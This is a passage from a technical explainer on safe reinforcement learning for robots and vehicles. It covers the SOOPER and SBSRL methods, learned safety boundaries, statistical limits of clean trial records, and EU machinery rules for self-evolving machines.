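Suppose the budget is 10, the car has already incurred a cost of 4, and λ is 5. On a familiar route, the networks predict a further cost of 3 and their disagreement adds up to 0.4. The pessimistic future cost is 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 5, so the total is 9, which is within the budget, and the learner continues. On an unfamiliar route, the predicted cost is also 3, but the disagreement adds up to 0.8. This raises the pessimistic future cost to 7 and the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. If more data halve the disagreement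 on the unfamiliar route, the learner may use it too.

This works for much the same reason as Kiemel and Kröger's stored braking motion. The learner acts only if the software has found that the cautious policy could take over right after that action and still finish the run within the budget. It repeats this check at every step, so the learner can regain control if the forecast improves.

How large λ must be is a problem, as it was with SafeOpt's confidence multiplier. The proof requires

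λ = C × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 + √d) × β / σ,

where C sets the scale of the costs, d is the number of quantities in the state, β is the multiplier on the model's uncertainty and σ is the size of the random noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 7, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ comes to about 7,200. A disagreement of only 0.001 at a single step would then add more than 7 to the forecast, and the learner would hardly ever act. In the experiments, λ is a setting that the researchers choose. On a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably, and smaller ones gave better performance. The theorem therefore explains why the design makes sense, but it doesn't certify the runs.

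### Simulated practice that ends at the handover

Much of the training takes place in runs simulated by the ensemble, where a crash does no damage. A simulated run ends at the point where the real machine would switch to the cautious policy. The run's final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from there.

For example, a shortcut might earn 3 units of reward before triggering a handover, and the cautious policy would then earn 4 more. A longer route might earn 9 without a handover. The learner chooses the longer route because 9 is more than 7, so it needs no separate penalty for danger. This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, for which good software already exists. When Wendl and colleagues left out the early endings, costs stayed high on the cart and on a simulated race car, because the learner got no signal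 that its plans would trigger a handover.

During practice, the learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, so it plans routes that would be informative. On the real machine, disagreement counts against an action, and the handover rule cuts a route short if it becomes too risky. The safe range hardly grows if the bonus is too small, but too large a bonus makes the learner waste time on states that are uncertain but useless.

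Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the machine differed from the one used to train the cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five and performed about as well as, or better than, every other method that did.

Another simulated test shows how much the learner gains from starting with the cautious policy's weights. A robot that had learned to reach a large target had to learn to reach a target half that size. Learners that started with random weights did not master the task in 200 episodes. A learner with trained weights and a simple braking routine as its fallback stayed within budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

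### Twice the reward on a real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and delays in the motors and motion-capture system made this harder. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER continued training on the real car.

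The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. By the end, the reward was about twice that of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. In a second experiment, the starting policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (roughly ten minutes) of real driving, and it also improved while the average cost stayed within budget. These results are good evidence for safe exploration because the policy was changing on the real car during the measurements.

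However, staying within a budget is a weaker result than having no violations. Touching a tyre adds the car's kinetic energy to the total that the budget limits, so the car can brush several tyres gently and still stay within budget. The published hardware curves are also averages over five seeds, so they don't show that every run stayed within budget.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. If γ is 0.99 per step, a collision five seconds into a run, at step 300, has only 5 percent of its full weight. A crash with a cost of 100 would use up 4.9 units of the budget. Wendl and colleagues report undiscounted costs in their experiments, the stricter measure, but their theorem covers the discounted total.

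A cost budget suits a toy car that survives small bumps, but not a fuel rail that may burst the first time the pressure crosses its threshold. Such a machine needs a constraint that holds at every step, and Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees for particular states to future work.

### Plans that must be safe under every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties for uncertainty often make a learner too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their new algorithm, SBSRL, keeps several possible models of the machine and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under every one.

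Suppose the budget is 10 and five models each predict a policy's cost. They predict 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12 for one policy, and 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 for another. SBSRL rejects the first policy, even though its average is lower (5.6 against 8.2), because one plausible model predicts a cost of 12. It accepts the second because all five predictions are within the budget.

The proof assumes that at least one of the models is close to the real machine. If the models are random draws from a Gaussian process, the number needed is at least

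ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, B is the limit on irregularity that SafeOpt also needs, and φ is a number that is larger when the required match is closer. For seven state quantities, with B and φ both at 1 and δ at 5 percent, the formula gives about 109,000 models, while the race-car experiment used five. Vignola and colleagues say that the neural network version is a heuristic and that their theorems don't cover it.

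SBSRL also requires each run to explore by visiting states whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise it looks for a safe policy that collects more information. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because running the safe policies would then add little new information.

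In two simulated swing-up tasks with Gaussian process models, SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks.

The hardware test used the same kind of race car, again at 60 commands a second. The model took 45 numbers as input, including past measurements and commands to account for delays. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 steps of real driving to train the ensemble, and SBSRL then ran for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The budget was 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget, while the version that checked only the average had higher costs.

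In simulation, SBSRL also stayed within budget and earned more reward than SOOPER. But the two methods have not been compared on the real car, and both hardware results come from similar cars, tasks and researchers. The simulated scores also don't capture a practical difference between the methods. SBSRL checks a policy before the run and then follows it to the end, while SOOPER keeps checking during the run and can hand over control partway through. If the car met a slippery patch of floor that none of the five models predicted, SOOPER would have a chance to respond.

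### Pushing objects of unknown weight

A robot that reaches into a crowded cupboard has to touch things, and it can't tell by looking which bottle is nearly empty and will topple. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) has a robot arm learn this by pushing gently. The software learns a map of which arm positions are safe and plans a route through it, without training a neural network policy.

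The safety signal is how far an object tips, and its threshold is known. A separate Gaussian process for each object learns how much it will tip when the arm pushes it from a given direction. The model uses the arm's position relative to the object, so measurements stay useful after the object has moved. A position is safe only if every object is likely to stay below the threshold.

Contact is hard to model with a Gaussian process because the tipping angle is zero until the arm touches the object. The researchers therefore add a term to the angle that rises smoothly as the arm approaches and reaches 5 at contact. A tipping limit of 18 degrees then becomes a threshold of 23 for the sum.

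A single limit doesn't protect every object equally. The simulated objects were 20 centimetres tall with a radius of 5 centimetres. An object of this size topples at a tilt of about 27 degrees if its centre of mass is 10 centimetres up, but at about 17 degrees, before it reaches the limit, if its centre of mass is 16 centimetres up. A robot that handles top-heavy objects needs a lower limit.

The method also accounts for random movement, since a pushed object may slide or turn unexpectedly. In 55 simulated trials, a version that ignored this randomness broke the limit 28 times. With an assumed random error of about 1.3 centimetres per 1-centimetre step, the arm broke the limit twice and reached its goal 45 times. With about 1.4 centimetres, it never broke the limit but reached its goal only 42 times. The difference between 2 violations and none is too small to show which setting is safer,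 but both are clearly better than ignoring the randomness.

On hardware, a Franka arm with a spatula moved across a table among Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. A camera tracked markers to measure how far each can tipped. The arm reached the far side in both an easy and a hard layout and kept every can's tilt within the limit. An arm that drove straight to the goal knocked cans over. The demonstration is convincing, but two layouts are not enough to estimate a violation rate, and driving straight to the goal is a weak baseline. The method also does not model collisions between objects, such as one can knocking over another.

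### Why the safe region can stop growing

SOOPER, SBSRL and the object-pushing method all learn more as they are able to go further, and can go further as they learn more. Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University made this mutual dependence into an algorithm. It starts with a model that lists every next state that each action might cause. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. It finds all the actions that are safe whichever listed state occurs, and after which the machine can always find another safe action.
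2. It collects data on those actions and uses them, together with a Lipschitz bound, to cross impossible next states off the list for untested actions.

For example, suppose a joint must stay at or below 7 degrees. An action of 1 moves it to 5 degrees, and an untested action of 2 might move it anywhere from 0 to 8 degrees, so the software forbids action 2. If the Lipschitz bound is 2 degrees per unit of action, action 2 must move the joint to between 3 and 7 degrees. The action passes this check, and if the joint can also stay safe afterwards, the software can try it and collect new data. If the bound is 4, action 2 could still move the joint to 8 degrees, so it stays forbidden no matter how many times the software repeats action 1.

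At this point the region and the model both stop improving, because neither can improve until the other does. This can happen very early, as it did in a simulation of a mass moving along a line. The true Lipschitz bound there was 1.73, and the model was exact within a small radius around the starting state.

| Assumed Lipschitz bound | Radius with an exact model | Share of the truly safe region found |
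|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 1.73 | 1 | 0.4% |

Overestimating the bound by 16 percent stopped exploration almost at once. Exploration probably drops more abruptly here than it would on a real machine, because positions and speeds in this simulation are whole numbers, and one more unit of movement becomes possible at a bound of exactly 2. But overestimation is still a problem on real machines, because engineers can rarely calculate the bound exactly and usually choose a high value to be safe.

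Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of the steepness bound and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But a learner whose estimate is too low also explores well until its first violation, so an engineer needs independent evidence for the bound. One source is the steepest changes in recorded data, with an allowance for steeper ones that the data missed.

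The algorithm found about 52 percent of the safe region for a pendulum and 96 percent for a vehicle steering round an obstacle, without a violation in either case. Both tests were simulations without random noise. The worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs multiplied by the cube of the number of next states listed for each pair. Halving the grid spacing for position, speed and action makes eight times as many pairs and about four times as many next states for each, so the calculation could take about 33,000 times as long. The race car problem is far too large for this algorithm, but the argument still applies to the car because a better learning algorithm can't obtain information that the safe data don't contain.

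### Whether the starting assumptions hold

SOOPER's proof assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the best policy that meets the budget. A good record from the usual starting position doesn't establish this, because the learner may hand over at high speed close to a tyre, where the cautious policy would never have taken the car. An engineer should therefore test the cautious policy from such states, as with any fallback. The assumption was only partly true for the legged robots. Google's robot fell four times with a recovery policy in place, and nearly one recovery in eleven failed on Daneshmand and colleagues' hardest robot.

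SBSRL needs at least one policy that stays within budget by a margin under every model that is plausible at the start. The object-pushing arm needs a starting area where it always has a safe move. This is the easiest of the three requirements to check, because the arm can start well away from the cans.

Calibrated uncertainty is harder to verify. An ensemble's networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. If the recorded laps never include a skid, for example, all five networks may predict good grip at a speed where the tyres will slide. The pessimistic forecast would then add almost no penalty for uncertainty at that speed. Comparing predictions with new measurements can reveal the problem only in situations that the car has already met.

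Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in simulation with random disturbances of up to 0.25 on commands that range from −1 to 1. It stayed within budget, although its cautious policy had trained without the disturbances. This gives some reassurance about jittery motors, but less about skids. The object-pushing method has a similar weakness. In simulated navigation over unknown ground, it broke the limit in 6.8 percent of 425 runs, mainly because of poor Gaussian process settings. Yang and colleagues note that an inexact model can still keep a machine safe if its errors overstate the danger.

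Finally, SOOPER and SBSRL both need the machine to return to a starting state after each episode. Someone can carry a toy car back to the line, but nobody can reset a cooling plant between trials. Google's robot walked back by itself. The object-pushing arm needs no resets, but it can get stuck because its software doesn't guarantee a safe way back once the cans have moved. The algorithm from Tsinghua assumes that an experiment can start in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on hardware.

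The cost budget also restarts at each reset, so it doesn't account for wear that builds up across episodes. With a budget of 15 per episode, the 75 episodes of one SBSRL run permit a total expected cost of 1,125. The tyres and bumpers of a toy car can withstand that, but in a gearbox that loses a little metal at every impact, the damage accumulates from one episode to the next.

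## Judging whether a learning run was safe

Researchers can call a learning run safe because it stayed within an average cost budget, as the race car's run did, or because no safety signal ever crossed its threshold. A reader therefore has to find out what the researchers measured, on which machine and how often.

### Five checks on a safety claim

Whether a run was safe depends first on what counted as a violation. If the motor with a threshold of 80 °C and a working limit of 76.1 °C reaches 77 °C, it has exceeded only the working limit, so one experimenter would report a violation and another a clean run. An average can also hide individual runs that go far over budget. Wendl and colleagues usually estimated a policy's cost in simulation by averaging 128 runs. A policy that cost 5 in 120 of those runs and 80 in the other eight would average 9.7 and pass with a budget of 10.

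The violation count also depends on which signals the software monitors. On their electric motor, Wang and colleagues tested three algorithms that search along one line at a time through the space of gains. These crossed a threshold 1, 4 and 5 times, against 39 or 61 times for the other algorithms. But the software monitored only the performance score for these three, so nobody checked whether they exceeded the energy limit that protects the motor. The three also improved the controller much less than the others did. For contact tasks, Zhang and colleagues recommend limits on a force's size, rate of change and impulse, and call for standard ways to measure violations.

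A claim of safe exploration has to count violations in every trial, from the first movement onwards. Dalal and colleagues report evaluation episodes without violations, for example, but these leave out the violations that occurred while they gathered data. A count that starts after training measures only the safety of the finished policy.

Next, separate the hardware from the simulation. The Go2's long walks, for example, tested a policy that had already finished learning in simulation.

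The fourth thing to look for is how often a fallback or an operator intervened, because interventions can prevent failures that a dangerous learner would otherwise have caused. Suppose a robot completes 100 trials without falling, but its recovery policy had to take over in 20 of them. If 8.7 percent of recoveries fail, as on one of the simulated robots described earlier, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 16 percent, so the absence of falls would be partly luck. A falling number of interventions is a good sign. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues found that their cautious policy took over less often as training went on.

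The last thing to check is whether the machine ever came near the boundary, because a robot that stands still also has no violations. Running a learner that ignores the limit can show that the limit mattered, but this is usually possible only in simulation. Wang and colleagues did this on three artificial problems. The unrestricted algorithm broke the limit in about 7, 19 and 63 percent of trials, while their own algorithm never did.

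### How little a clean record proves

If each trial has the same independent chance p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate after n clean trials, which is roughly 3 / n.

| Trials | Highest rate if none had a violation | Highest rate if one did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
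| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

After 60 clean trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials if none has a violation, and about 4,700 if one does.

Even these figures are too optimistic for a learning run, because its trials are not independent. Each trial depends on a model fitted to the earlier ones, so one bad kernel setting can make a whole series unsafe. The trials also share a machine, a room and often a battery. The risk also changes as the learner moves away from its starting settings, so fifty safe trials near those settings are weak evidence that a trial at the edge of the explored range will be safe.

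Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with an effective number of trials,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials in each run and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same run. For five runs of 100 trials with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 500 / 10.9, or about 46. The highest plausible rate then rises from 0.6 to 6.3 percent. A record without violations contains no information about ρ, so the engineer has to assume a value.

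The most cautious choice is to count each run as one trial. Five clean runs then still allow a 45 percent chance of a violation in the next run, and it takes 59 clean runs to bring that below 5 percent. Counting each control step as a trial overstates the evidence. A car that receives 60 commands a second goes through 36,000 control steps in ten minutes, but consecutive steps are so similar that they amount to far fewer trials.

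Measured margins can provide more evidence of safety than a count of failures. The Go2 walked for a total of 6.1 hours under its thermal policy on two endurance runs without a thermal shutdown. The absence of shutdowns rules out only rates above about one every two hours. But the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature on one course and 22 °C below it on the other, which makes a shutdown under the same conditions very unlikely. Neither result applies to a hotter day or a heavier load.

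A proof can cover trials that nobody has run, but only if its assumptions hold. The race car's theorem assumes a safe fallback, correct uncertainty estimates, normally distributed noise and a known limit on how abruptly the car's motion can change. Hitting a tyre changes the car's speed almost instantly, which puts that limit in doubt. If a proof gives a 95 percent probability of safety and an engineer is 80 percent sure of its assumptions, the proof supports a figure of only 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent. The 80 percent is itself a judgement, as the dispute over SafeOpt's confidence bounds showed.

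### The checks applied to six machines

All six studies below produced results on real hardware, but in the last one the learning took place in simulation.

| Study and machine | What counted | Violations on hardware | Fallback or other help | Was the limit within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schillinger and colleagues, car fuel rail | Pressure above the maximum | 1 in 50 measurements while learning | Automatic pressure cut-out | Yes, the violation was close to the boundary |
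| Wang and colleagues, electric motor | Crossing any of three thresholds | 39 in 500 trials while learning | None in the algorithm | Yes, most crossings came while widening the safe range |
| Liu and colleagues, air hockey arm | Joint limits and distance from the table | Close to zero in test shots every 500 episodes | None; a second robot returned the puck | Yes, the largest violation was slightly above zero |
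| Yang, Zhang and colleagues, legged robot | Falls | 0 in two tasks and 4 in a third while learning | Recovery policy, still in use 67.5% of the time at the end of the hardest task | Yes, the robot fell |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car | Average cost above a budget | None in the averages over five seeds while learning | Cautious policy | Yes, tyres stood between the car and its goal |
| Ségas and colleagues, Go2 | Thermal shutdown | 0 in two runs of the finished policy | Built-in shutdown, not triggered | Yes, the baseline policy overheated |

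The fuel rail study has the clearest result for a hard physical limit, because the researchers counted crossings of a real threshold from the first measurement on the car. Its sample is small, however. The legged robot study is the most informative about outside help, because it records both the falls and the use of the recovery policy. None of the six studies has close to 3,000 independent hardware trials without a violation, so none can show by counting alone that the violation rate is below 0.1 percent.

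### Testing a learned boundary before relying on it

Engineers should test a learned boundary on whole runs that were not used to fit it. If they set aside random readings instead, most of those readings will be nearly identical to ones in the fitting data recorded two seconds earlier, and the model will look better than it is. The Go2 team avoided this by leaving out one complete run at a time when choosing the structure of its thermal model.

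A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. A model that correctly classifies all 950 test settings far from the boundary but only 25 of the 50 near it has an overall accuracy of 97.5 percent, even though it is wrong half the time near the boundary. The engineer should report the results near the boundary separately. The report should also count unsafe settings that the model classifies as safe separately from safe settings that it classifies as unsafe, because only the first kind of error can break the machine.

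Collecting data near the boundary of safe operation is easier on a machine with a reliable protective shutdown. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* reports that ten of the 21 recordings used to check the Go2's model ended in thermal shutdown. The model's small errors were therefore measured partly at the temperatures that matter most, those near shutdown. On a machine without such protection, tests have to stop at the working limit, so the boundary beyond it can only be predicted.

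The model's stated uncertainty should be tested separately. If a model gives an upper bound that the true value should stay below 95 percent of the time, about 10 of 200 independent test readings should exceed it. Chance could easily make that 14, but 25 would show that the bound is too low. The engineer can then raise it until it covers 95 percent of the readings and repeat the test on fresh runs. Wendl and colleagues mention such recalibration as an option. Checking a 99.9 percent bound takes thousands of readings, as does showing a 0.1 percent violation rate, because the events being counted are so rare.

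A boundary that passes all these tests can still become wrong later. In the one-motor thermal model, if dust reduces the cooling rate from 0.5 to 0.4 watts per degree, a motor producing 10 watts of heat settles 5 °C hotter than before, and one producing 30 watts settles 15 °C hotter. A check at light load could therefore miss a change that is dangerous at heavy load. A few fixed reference trials, including one close to the working limit, are worth repeating after repairs, after a change of load and at the start of each season.

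The Go2's model still worked on a second robot and with heavier loads, but Ségas and colleagues recorded all their data indoors, away from wind and direct sun. They note that another team had to slow its robot down in summer trials to keep the front-leg motors from overheating.

Reference trials also need an alarm rule. If the engineer compares one trial a week with a range that should contain 95 percent of results, a healthy machine will cause a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. With a 99 percent range, false alarms drop to about one every two years, but a small change takes longer to detect. After a real alarm, the learner should return to its initial safe set and measure again.

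### What European law requires of machines that keep learning

For machines sold in Europe, staying within limits while learning is also becoming a legal duty. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Some older guides give 14 January, which was the date until a correction listed by IBF Solutions. The law firm Gowling WLG notes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that there is no transition period. It also summarises the main rule for "self-evolving" machines, which is close to the requirement of safe exploration: they must operate within defined limits however their behaviour changes.

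The risk assessment that manufacturers must make before the sale should cover software updates they already foresee and risks from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life. CEMA, the European association of the farm machinery industry, adds in *The new machinery regulation is published* that the assessment should consider where the machine will move and what tasks it will perform. Manufacturers must also provide for storing data each time safety software makes a decision. Such a log could supply the count of interventions that many research papers leave out.

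Whoever makes a substantial change to a machine, even if they are not its manufacturer, has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the rules. An owner who adds a learner that the manufacturer did not plan for makes such a change if the learner creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and this calls for significant new protective measures.

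The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories, including safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A learned layer that stops a robot arm before it hits a person would probably belong in this category if it kept learning after the sale. It is less clear whether it would if the manufacturer froze the network before selling it. The certification company Intertek (2025) says the regulation has no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and warns that the term covers far more than many technologists might assume.

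The rules changed again on 27 July 2026, when an EU amendment removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for those requirements exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Member states may also allow real-world tests of AI systems in machinery if they first adopt a framework that protects health and safety. This could matter to a company that wants its machine to explore at a customer's site.

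The amendment also clarifies that an AI system that only optimises performance is not a safety component under the AI Act unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This gives engineers another reason to put a fixed, independent cut-out behind the learner, because the cut-out helps them argue that the learner's failure would not endanger anyone.

Critics see a two-year gap. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. It argues that the machinery regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on data governance and quality management, and that voluntary standards can't replace them. The criticism of those missing duties is fair, but it understates the existing protection. From January 2027, self-evolving machines must stay within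 defined limits, and safety components that keep learning need third-party assessment, whether or not the Commission has finished its work.

Standards supply the more detailed limits. Zhang and colleagues point to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people, for limits on force and speed and requirements for safety monitoring. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025, with one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. An engineer can take a contact-force threshold from such a standard, but still has to show with data from the machine that the learner stays below it.
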